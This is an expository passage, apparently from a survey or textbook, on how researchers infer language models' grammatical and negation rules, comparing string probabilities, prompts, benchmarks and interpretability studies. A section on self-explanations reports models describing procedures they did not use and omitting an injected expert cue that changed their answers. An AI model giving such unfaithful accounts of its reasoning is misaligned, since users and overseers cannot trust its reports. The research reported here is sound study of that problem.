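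The other two methods use metalinguistic prompts. A forced-choice prompt labels the sentences A and B and asks which is better. Models often favour one label or position whatever the sentences are, so the observer asks twice, swapping the order. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, combines the evidence from both orders. If *C*<sub>A</sub> is the prompt with the good sentence as A, and *C*<sub>B</sub> the prompt with it as B, the model gets the pair right when

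$$P(\text{A}\mid C_A)\times P(\text{B}\mid C_B) > P(\text{B}\mid C_A)\times P(\text{A}\mid C_B).$$

A model might answer "A" with probability 0.9 when the good sentence comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Recording only the more likely answer would give one success and one failure. But multiplying the probabilities across the two orders gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the correct answers and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong ones. The model prefers the good sentence, and its bias towards "A" cancels out because each product includes one "A" answer and one "B" answer.

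A yes/no prompt shows one sentence at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. Here the correction removes a general tendency to answer "Yes":

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid C_{\text{good}})\times P(\text{No}\mid C_{\text{bad}}) > P(\text{Yes}\mid C_{\text{bad}})\times P(\text{No}\mid C_{\text{good}}).$$

If a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.80 for the bad one, it passes this test, because 0.95 × 0.20 is more than 0.80 × 0.05. An observer who saw only the more likely label would see "Yes" both times and might conclude that the model had no agreement rule.

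### Hu and Levy's warning

Prompts became a popular way to test grammar because they need no technical access and resemble the questions linguists ask people. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warned that prompts test a model's ability to answer questions as well as its grammar. A model may correctly give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To answer "What word is most likely to come next?" about the same fragment, it must also understand the question and report the result. Hu and colleagues later pointed out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could have learned as much grammar as any other model, but couldn't answer a question about whether a sentence was grammatical.

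Hu and Levy compared probabilities with prompted answers on three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were to predict a sentence's last word, choose the more plausible of two words, judge single sentences and compare two sentences. Probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one, at least for models that performed above chance. Prompted answers correlated more weakly with the probabilities as the task and its wording became less like next-word prediction.

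Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on a metalinguistic prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. They also suggested a version of the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model's string probabilities would correspond to its competence and its prompted answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against applying this distinction to language models because a person can correct a slip given more time, while a model's errors directly reflect what it has learned. Hu and Levy replied that models sometimes do correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning.

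Their six models were small or old by current standards, and their prompts contained no worked examples. Later studies found that larger models respond to prompts much more accurately. Those findings leave open whether a large model's correct answers draw on the same knowledge as its probabilities.

### Do a model's answers reflect its own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs from the standard test set BLiMP and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair, they computed two preferences. The direct preference is the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. For forced choices, the prompted preference is half the difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the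 forced-choice formula above.

A correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities wouldn't by itself show that the answers are based on those probabilities. Any two good models prefer mostly the same sentences, so one model's answers will also predict the other's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in its random seed, as they should if the model can introspect.

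All the models scored above chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with probabilities, and the larger ones did better with prompts. But the two methods agreed only a little more than their accuracy alone would produce. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.25. For example, two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs, with unrelated errors, would agree on 82% of them. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only 86.5%.

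To test introspection, Song and colleagues used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of closely related models, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. This small advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how similar the two models' probabilities were. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in texts ranging from Wikipedia to random word sequences, also found no evidence of introspection.

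Models that differ only in their random seed assign such similar probabilities that answers based entirely on one model's probabilities would predict the other's almost as well. Comparing them could therefore show only a small advantage for a model in predicting its own probabilities. A base model and its instruction-tuned version differ more, so comparing them could show a larger advantage, but those comparisons showed none either. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings or larger closed models might give a different result.

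Other studies have found some introspection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the experiment didn't control for how similar the models were. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have special access to their own behaviour, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. The survey calls the evidence mixed. An observer therefore can't assume that a rule fitting a model's prompted answers also fits its string probabilities, even if both are highly accurate.

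### Semantic focus

Pasternak compared the methods on sentences whose meaning depends on which part is emphasised. Linguists call that part the focus. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, because the teacher got nothing else, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because the friend got one too. Both sentences are good English, so a model can identify which one fits only by combining the position of the focus with the context.

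Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs covering six constructions, including sentences with "only", "too" and "usually", and answers to questions, such as "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" Each pair appeared in eight versions, each with a different kind of emphasis, such as capitals, bold or italics, for 2,256 pairs in all. Pasternak tested seventeen models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, ranging from 600 million to 35 billion parameters. The tests used string probabilities, two wordings of a forced-choice prompt and two wordings of a yes/no prompt.

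A model could do well without using the context if emphasis usually fell on the more natural word, for example on "vicar" instead of "the". Pasternak therefore ran every pair again without the context. The larger models tended to score slightly above chance on these controls, so the test set has some bias of this kind. But they scored much higher with the context, which means they were using it.

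With string probabilities, all seventeen models scored above chance. Smaller models did worse with prompts than with string probabilities, but larger ones did better, especially on forced choices. Forced-choice prompts clearly beat string probabilities in five combinations of model and wording, and by a wide margin in the four that involved Gemma 4 models. The highest score, 95.3%, came from a forced choice put to the largest Gemma 4 model. Wording also mattered, since for two of these Gemma models only one of the two forced-choice prompts beat string probabilities.

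Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely produce bold type or capitals unless something in the conversation calls for them. Both sentences in a pair are therefore unlikely outputs, which makes the difference between their probabilities a noisier signal. In a forced choice, the emphasis is part of the input, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would produce it. The prompt also contains both sentences, which makes clear what the model has to compare. Yes/no prompts have only the first advantage, and they did worse, though better wording might have improved their results.

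If this explanation is right, less familiar emphasis should reduce accuracy more for string probabilities than for forced choices. In a second experiment, Pasternak marked the focus with random strings of three to five symbols, placing each string before the emphasised words and its reverse after them. Accuracy with string probabilities stayed above chance for every model, so what the models had learned about focus wasn't limited to familiar kinds of emphasis. As predicted, accuracy fell more for string probabilities than for forced choices, even after allowing for accuracy differences in the first experiment. Forced choices clearly beat string probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and wording, up from five. Yes/no prompts scored close to chance.

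The experiments covered only one area of language, so it isn't clear how widely the advantage holds. Pasternak suggests testing other kinds of text that models are unlikely to write, such as nonsense sentences, non-standard dialects and plainly false statements. For now, the results extend Hu and Levy's warning to string probabilities. A poor score doesn't prove that a rule is missing if the test sentences are in a style the model avoids.

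### Separate knowledge, or production and comprehension?

Pasternak discusses two ways to understand the gap between prompted answers and string probabilities if Song and colleagues are right that models don't introspect. On one view, a model's judgments about language rest on facts it has learned, as someone might know a bread recipe or a chess opening. Prompts would then measure knowledge about language, and only string probabilities would measure the ability to use it. Song and colleagues similarly conclude that prompted answers contain real information about language, but that researchers shouldn't confuse it with the knowledge a model uses to produce text.

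The other view compares string probabilities to production and prompts to comprehension. A language model has to interpret its input as well as produce an output, and it may use different knowledge for each. Prompted answers would then reveal part of its linguistic ability, even if they didn't match its string probabilities.

The null result fits both views, since both allow a model's answers to disagree with its probabilities. The random symbols are some evidence for the second view, because larger models made good forced choices with them even though no grammar book describes them. But a model could recognise the symbols as a form of emphasis and then apply a fact it had learned about "only". A better test would require the model to interpret the sentence without judging it. An observer could present "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" and ask whether Mary's friend got one. Pasternak recommends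 tasks of this general kind, which don't ask about language, and suggests writing computer code.

A prompt is part of the input, so the same model can follow one rule when it continues a text and another when it answers a question about the text. Each candidate rule should therefore specify which output it is meant to predict. If continuations and answers both favour the same rule on inputs for which the candidate rules predict different outputs, the observer has better evidence that the rule applies generally.

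### When the output format changes the score

The required answer format can also create or hide a failure. COGS, the test with logical formulas as answers, marks a formula correct only if it matches the expected one symbol for symbol. It numbers variables by word position, counting from zero, so the formula for "A cat rolled Lina" contains "cat(x_1)". Replacing x_1 with x_7 throughout wouldn't change the meaning, but COGS would mark the formula wrong.

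Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, measured the effect of such details on small networks, training each one 20 times. One part of the test uses names that appeared only by themselves in training, such as "Paula", as the objects of sentences. Removing the "x" and the underscore from the formulas, leaving only the number, raised a transformer's average score on this part from 62% to 81%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to write "x" after a comma. In the original training formulas, "x" followed a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, followed one 4,279 times.

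Another part tests nesting, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted". Training sentences had up to two levels of nesting, and test sentences had three to twelve. The networks scored close to zero. But the longer sentences also needed higher variable numbers than any in training, so the low scores didn't necessarily show that the networks couldn't apply a rule repeatedly. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples, which added higher numbers but no deeper nesting. The networks then did far better on the nested sentences than any previously published system.

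A different format can make networks look better than they are. An earlier version of COGS removed all variables, and scores rose sharply. Its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" mentions a zebra who needs something and a zebra who walks, but doesn't indicate that they are the same animal. A network could therefore get full marks without identifying who was meant to walk.

Wu and colleagues' revised test, ReCOGS, gives variables random numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering, with the parts of a formula in any order. This removed some obstacles but made other parts of the task harder. When the researchers restored the numbering by word position, both kinds of network they tested improved, which suggests that the original numbering had helped the networks track who did what. Format also matters in tests of negation scope. An observer can check for such effects by testing the network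 with two formats that express the same meanings. A failure in only one format is weak evidence about the rule for combining meanings.

### Asking a model for its own rule

When asked which rule it uses, a model can describe a standard one while doing something else. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Researchers who examined its internal activity instead found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95.

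Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model described the school method, which gives the right answer but isn't the procedure the model used. If both procedures always gave the same total, checking more sums wouldn't reveal the mistake, though logits can sometimes distinguish two ways of adding. Anthropic's method captures only part of a model's computation, so the account of the two processes is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such mismatches: a model can reach an answer by several routes at once, while a written explanation presents one step after another.

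Explanations can also leave out something that affected the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When explaining their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's opinion as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar minimal-pair test, which checks whether adding one word, such as "secretly", changes a model's decision and whether its explanation mentions that word.

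Self-explanations still contain some useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the models whose explanations helped most, seeing the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A model's stated rule is therefore worth adding to the list of candidates and testing on separating inputs like any other.

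Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether models could report a complete rule that the researchers had chosen. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights *p*<sub>i</sub> for five attributes, including price and noise, and preferred the item *x* with the higher score:

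$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\frac{x_i-a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max}-a_i^{\min}}.$$

The fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. The training examples included only which item to choose, not the weights. Afterwards, the researchers estimated the weights from each model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense.

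A model can perform well on a task without being able to describe the rule it follows. Early in training, the weights estimated from the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. Later in training the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately, and two of them reported weights that tended to correlate negatively with those estimated from their choices.

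Direct training can improve such reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 on kinds of choices that this training hadn't covered. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring how they made each decision. In either case, an observer can use an accurate report to predict a model's choices, and can check the report against weights estimated from those choices.

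## Negation: what error patterns reveal about the rule

To follow a correct rule for negation, a network must recognise the cue, work out its scope, and exclude the right content. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the cue is "not" and the scope is being the capital of Spain, so the network can name any city except Madrid.

A network that wrongly answers "Madrid" may have missed the negation cue, or it may have detected the cue and still failed to rule Madrid out. That answer alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers look at how errors vary across many related items, because different faulty rules produce errors on different items.

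### None, one or two negations

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,202 sets of six items that vary the number of negations and their scope. The task in each item is to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't imply that he fell off a racehorse, but "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does imply that he did not fall off a racehorse. The "not" changes the answer because the fall is in its scope. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the fall is outside the scope, so the answer is the same as without the negation. Two negations with the fall in their scope, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", cancel out.

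The table gives the percentage of correct answers that three faulty rules would produce, followed by the scores of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after two kinds of training. "In scope" means that the negation applies to the fall.

| Negations in the item | Ignore negation | Reverse if there is exactly one negation | Reverse if any negation is in scope | DeBERTa, general training | DeBERTa, with single negations added |
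|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 | 96.2 |
| One, out of scope | 100 | 0 | 100 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Two, both out of scope | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| Two, both in scope | 100 | 100 | 0 | 91.0 | 8.9 |
| One, in scope | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, one of them in scope | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

After general training on inference examples, DeBERTa's scores closely matched the rule that ignores negation. The researchers then added training sentences with no negation or one in scope. The network now got single negations right but failed when two should have cancelled, as predicted by a rule that reverses once if there is any negation in scope. The added sentences fitted that rule as well as the correct one. Once the training data included items like those in the test, DeBERTa scored 100% on all six kinds.

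Perfect scores are less informative about procedure. She et al. describe two correct programs, one that checks each negation separately and one that counts the negations in scope. Both give the same answers on every item, so the test can't distinguish them.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was harder to classify. With the best prompt, it scored 82% overall and at least 89% on the four kinds of item that a model can answer correctly while ignoring negation. It scored 69% and 43% on the other two kinds. On those, guessing would give 50% and consistently ignoring negation would give 0%, so the model may have ignored negation on some items but not others.

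The same model did much better when the researchers asked it to finish short stories. In one, Glen is not a fan of learning math, and the text breaks off as he finds out that his new school requires calculus. The model's endings made sense 92% of the time, or 95% when the prompt included four examples. Its errors on the inference items were therefore not evidence of a general inability to handle negation.

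### How accuracy can fall as models grow

Larger language models usually answer questions better, but some early models got worse at questions containing "not" as they grew. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) studied this with NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two possible answers each. One original question, "Child wants?", with the answer "love", became "Child does not want?", with the choices "love" and "marriage".

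They treated the task as a combination of two abilities. Let *t*₁ be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and *s*₂ the probability that it treats a negated question differently from the original. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then

$$t = t_1 s_2 + (1-t_1)(1-s_2).$$

The first term covers cases where the model answers the original question correctly and changes its answer when the question is negated. The second covers cases where it answers the original question incorrectly and keeps the same answer, which happens to be right for the negated question.

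If a model ignores "not" completely, *s*₂ is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − *t*₁. Raising its accuracy on the original questions from 60% to 90% then lowers its accuracy on the negated ones from 40% to 10%. More generally, the slope of *t* against *t*₁ is 2*s*₂ − 1, so better question answering lowers accuracy on the negated questions whenever *s*₂ is below one half. Zhang and colleagues found that question answering improved steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from originals stayed near chance and then rose abruptly. Together these trends can make accuracy on the negated questions follow a U-shaped curve as models grow.

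Four GPT-3 models of increasing size scored 44%, 47%, 61% and 76% on the original questions. If they had ignored negation, they would have scored 56%, 53%, 39% and 24% on the negated ones. Their actual scores were 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%.

The formula fits later models less well. Text-davinci-002 answered 94% of the original questions correctly and distinguished negated from original questions 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate *s*₂ by rescaling that second figure so that chance becomes 0. This gives an *s*₂ of 0.9 and a predicted accuracy of 85% on negated questions, but the model scored 56%. Detecting a negation is evidently not enough to answer the question correctly. The researchers meant the formula to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores.

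On a two-choice test, a very low score can be more informative than one near 50%, which a model would get by guessing. One OpenAI model scored 9% when its prompt included a few solved examples, so it must nearly always have chosen the answer to the question without "not". When the solved examples also spelled out the reasoning, the same model scored 89%, so the rule that described its answers depended on the prompt.

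### When models repeat their answers

Two-choice questions don't show what alternative a model would come up with itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used open questions. They created 105,048 pairs of prompts, each an ordinary prompt and a version with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The prompts covered general facts, invented worlds described in an accompanying text, and pictures.

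For each question that a model originally answered correctly, the researchers checked whether its answer changed under negation and, if so, whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals. Another language model made these judgments, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of human judges 96% of the time. The table shows averages over the half of the pairs reserved for testing.

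| Model | Original questions correct (%) | Answer changed under negation (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

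None of the models ignored negation altogether, since their answers would then never have changed. But all of them repeated a correct answer in at least 37% of cases, even though they had just correctly identified what to exclude.

Two further patterns narrow down the possible rules. On average across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, though the relationship varied between models. Models also tended to give certain answers under negation, and were more likely to repeat the original answer when it was one of these. This held in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question source that the researchers could evaluate.

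Someone who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain can use that knowledge to avoid saying "Madrid". A model with this kind of rule would find the original answer, exclude it and choose something else. Greater confidence in the original answer shouldn't make the model repeat it, and if the alternative it usually gives happened to be the excluded answer, it would choose another.

The errors fit better with a rule in which negation lowers the score of the original answer, raises the score of a default answer of the same kind, and the model gives whichever answer now scores highest. Suppose a model's logits for the capital of Spain are 8 for "Madrid", 5 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome", and negation subtracts 2 from the original answer and adds 2 to the default, "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", which scores 7 against 6 for "Madrid". If "Madrid" had started at 10, it would still have scored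 higher than "Paris", 8 to 7, and the model would have repeated its original answer.

For France, "Paris" is both the original answer and the default, so the two adjustments cancel and the model outputs "Paris" again. A rule that excluded the original answer would have produced a different city. These numbers are invented, but the rule explains both patterns and why the changed answers are usually of the right kind.

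Another possible explanation for the behaviour is that people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. It might do so more often when its confidence in the original answer is high. The researchers filtered the prompts for grammar and meaning but deliberately kept questions that sounded unusual. A tendency to correct apparent mistakes doesn't so easily explain why a favourite answer makes repetition more likely.

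### Testing the rule inside the models

Yoon and colleagues had access to the open models' weights, so they could test whether those models used something like this rule internally. They recorded a model's activations for both prompts in a pair, then changed selected activations and observed the effect on the answer. Their main analysis used Gemma 3 12B.

Negation changed the activations at the end of the prompt in a similar way across questions. When the model had handled the negation successfully, subtracting the average change from the negated prompt's activations brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the change was contributing to the model's success.

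The researchers then looked for the components that this signal affects. Some were attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a prompt to later ones. Under negation, certain heads drew less information from words such as "Spain", so they promoted the original answer less strongly. Other heads promoted answers of the right kind in general. A set of neurons tended to promote the same particular answers even when the original answer differed. This mechanism is close to the rule that the errors suggested.

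To check that these components mattered, the researchers set five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without negation. This moved the relative probabilities of the two answers 35.2% of the way back to where they were for the original prompt. Doing the same to randomly chosen components moved them only 2.2%.

In many failures, the model responded to "not", but too weakly. The same components were active as in successful cases, but one head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" only from 38.1% to 17.2%, compared with 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in about 41% of a set of failures.

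The evidence is less complete for other models. Subtracting the average change had almost no effect on the relative probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3.5 9B at the layer used for the main comparison. Strengthening the selected components reduced repetition in all four models examined, but the researchers did not find in any of them that the heads had given the original answer more support in the failed cases. It is therefore still uncertain why confidence is associated with repetition.

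High scores on negated questions can be misleading. After the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to give specified alternatives to negated questions, it changed its answer in 96.8% of test cases from the same source. But a single answer now made up about 92% of its responses within a typical category, compared with 9% before. When that answer was also the original one, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2%. It had learned to rely more on default answers, which works for most questions.

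Those questions are separating inputs, because a rule that excludes the original answer and a rule that gives a default produce different responses to them. A training method that required a larger correction when the model was more confident did better on them, but reached only 40.2%.

### Which step goes wrong?

To translate a negated sentence, a model must recognise the negation and attach it to the right part of the sentence, but it doesn't have to think of an alternative. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models almost always preserved negation when translating between English and French, Vietnamese or Chinese. Yoon and colleagues also tested four of these models, whose repeated answers in that study are therefore unlikely to come from a general failure to notice "not". However, many of the translated sentences had only one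 clause, which made the scope of the negation easy to identify.

A direct test of cues and scope gave worse results, but for much weaker models. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B (from 2021) and Qwen3-4B. The models received ten solved examples and a new sentence from a review, and had to infer the task without instructions. One task was to find the cue. The others were to identify the scope of a marked cue and give the answer in one of four formats.

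For "I do not call customer service often", the models had to copy out the scope of the negation ("not call customer service often"), put brackets around it, give its last word, or label each token 1 if it was in scope and 0 if it was not. The researchers compared the results with simple strategies that need no understanding of negation.

| Task | GPT-J-6B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Simple strategy (%) |
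|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 (always answer "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 (the cue and everything after it) |
| Bracket the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 (the cue and everything after it) |
| Give its last word | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 (last word of the sentence) |
| Label each token | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 (the cue and everything after it) |

Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat a simple strategy, and only when copying or bracketing. It copied the scope correctly 76% of the time but named the scope's last word correctly only 33% of the time, even though the copied phrase includes that word. An observer who used only the last-word format would have seriously underestimated the model's ability to find scope. The 0% scores for labelling are even harder to interpret, because that format also requires the model to produce exactly the right number of digits.

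Even the 76% is only moderate evidence of a scope rule, because in more than half of the sentences the scope runs from the cue to the end. Sentences in which it stops earlier would be a better test.

Stronger models can follow quite intricate rules for "not" when the prompt states them. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, used puzzles such as "*e* is true if *f* is not true, and *f* is true if *e* is not true". There are two consistent solutions, one with *e* true and one with *f* true. Whether *e* follows depends on how one reads "not":

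- If a statement only has to hold in some consistent solution, the answer is yes.
- If it has to hold in every consistent solution, the answer is no.
- A third reading allows statements to be undefined, and *e* is undefined.
- A fourth counts "not *f*" as true once an attempt to prove *f* fails. Here the attempt goes round in circles and never ends.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 120 puzzles in the main set correctly, whichever reading the prompt specified. When the prompt specified no reading, the two models agreed with each other on all 120. Three open models were much less accurate, and the best of them scored between 59% and 74% depending on the reading.

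Claude Sonnet 5 can apply a stated rule for "not" through long chains of conditions, yet it often fails to exclude an answer it knows when asked a short, odd question. It repeated its answer in about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases. The puzzles may be easier for it because they define exactly what "not" should do and leave nothing to look up. Yoon and colleagues tested only two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so repetition rates may differ for other commercial models.

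### "Unable" and "not able"

English can also negate a word with a prefix or suffix, as in "unable" or "careless" (affixal negation). A network might process "unable" by combining "un-" with "able", or it might have learned "unable" as a separate word, much as it learned "awful". If it learned "unable" as a separate word, we can learn little about its rule for negation from its success with that word.

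How the model splits text into tokens also matters, since it may receive "unable" whole or in pieces. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) studied how language models represent 2,089 affixal negations under different ways of splitting words.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding "not" to a question made larger models do worse, but adding "un-" or "in-" to a word in the question did not clearly do so. They suspect this is because a prefix replaces one word with another instead of adding a word. That fits the idea that models learn many prefixed words whole.

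*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that most of the models it tested did somewhat worse on affixal negation than on single-word cues such as "not". On CondaQA, a test of questions about passages containing negation, RoBERTa scored 51.3% with affixal cues and 57.2% with single-word ones. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.4% and 60.5%. The passages differed as well as the cues, so these aren't minimal pairs.

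Tan and Blanco also trained the models further to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Training on affixal cues raised RoBERTa's overall score from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% for single-word cues. But the affixal cues were much more varied. When the researchers used six cues of each type, with equal numbers of examples, the scores were 66.4% and 66.1%. Further training on text without negation, using a different prediction task, raised RoBERTa's score to 63.9%, so most of its improvement may have had nothing to do with negation. This control lowered the other three models' scores, but affixal training had improved those by at most 3.3 points.

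Prefixes can also change how a model answers a yes/no question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. They compared the prefixes "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" and found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same logical meaning. However, in ordinary conversation "Is it not correct that…?" often invites the answer "yes", which complicates the comparison.

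Many of the models gave mostly the same answer whatever the question. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and took the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0 on this measure, even if "yes" is usually right. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

### Correct processing behind a wrong answer

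A model that makes the errors described so far may still have a component that processes negation correctly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they compared the logits of two answers, one correct for each prompt.

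The models chose the right answer for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but only 45% to 58% of those with it. Judging by the answers alone, the models seemed to be guessing on prompts with negation. But adding "not" moved the two logits in the right direction relative to each other in 95% to 98% of pairs.

Suppose that without "not", a model gives "frog" a logit of 9 and "mammal" 3. With "not", it gives them 7 and 6. It still wrongly prefers "frog", but the lead has fallen from 6 to 1. An observer who can see logits could detect this without examining the model's internals. The shift refutes the rule that ignores negation, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the correct rule, because a rule that merely weakens the original answer would also cause it. Interaction scores can measure the size of the shift for different words, including cases like "not bad".

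Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favoured words commonly associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt contained "not". Blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer that worked best for each model. Since blocking attention can't add a rule to a network, the remaining components must already have been able to process many of these negations.

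Earlier layers contained signs of that processing. In over 80% of examples, attention in the middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, it suppressed words related to the negated concept. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly construct a representation of what "not gas" means and rely less on suppression.

Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In their account, the correction itself is often too weak or pushes towards an answer that should be excluded, whereas Zhou and colleagues blame competition from a separate shortcut. The two teams used different kinds of prompt, and Zhou and colleagues studied language models that had not been further trained to act as assistants, so both accounts could be right about the cases they examined. In both accounts, a model can process "not" and still repeat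 the original answer.

A wrong answer shows that the network's output doesn't follow the correct rule on that input, but it is much weaker evidence that no part of the network computes the rule. An observer who sees only the output labels can't tell whether the rule is missing or something else overrides it.

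## Inflection and word formation: comparing a network with rule and analogy models

A network that handles "unable" or "walked" correctly may have learned the whole word. Psychologists have the same problem with children, and in 1958 Jean Berko addressed it by inventing words. Berko showed people an imaginary creature and said "This is a wug", then showed them two and asked them to complete "Now there are two...". Anyone who answered "wugs" could not have been repeating a plural they had heard. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020) notes that a speaker could treat "wug" like "dog", which adds an ending, or like "sheep", which doesn't.

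The answer "wugs" shows that the speaker can extend the plural to new words, but it doesn't show how. The speaker may have a rule that adds a "z" sound to any noun ending in a sound like "g". Or they may notice that "wug" resembles "bug", "mug" and "rug", whose plurals they remember, and treat it the same way. Linguists call this analogy, and it requires stored examples and a sense of which words are similar, but no general rule about nouns.

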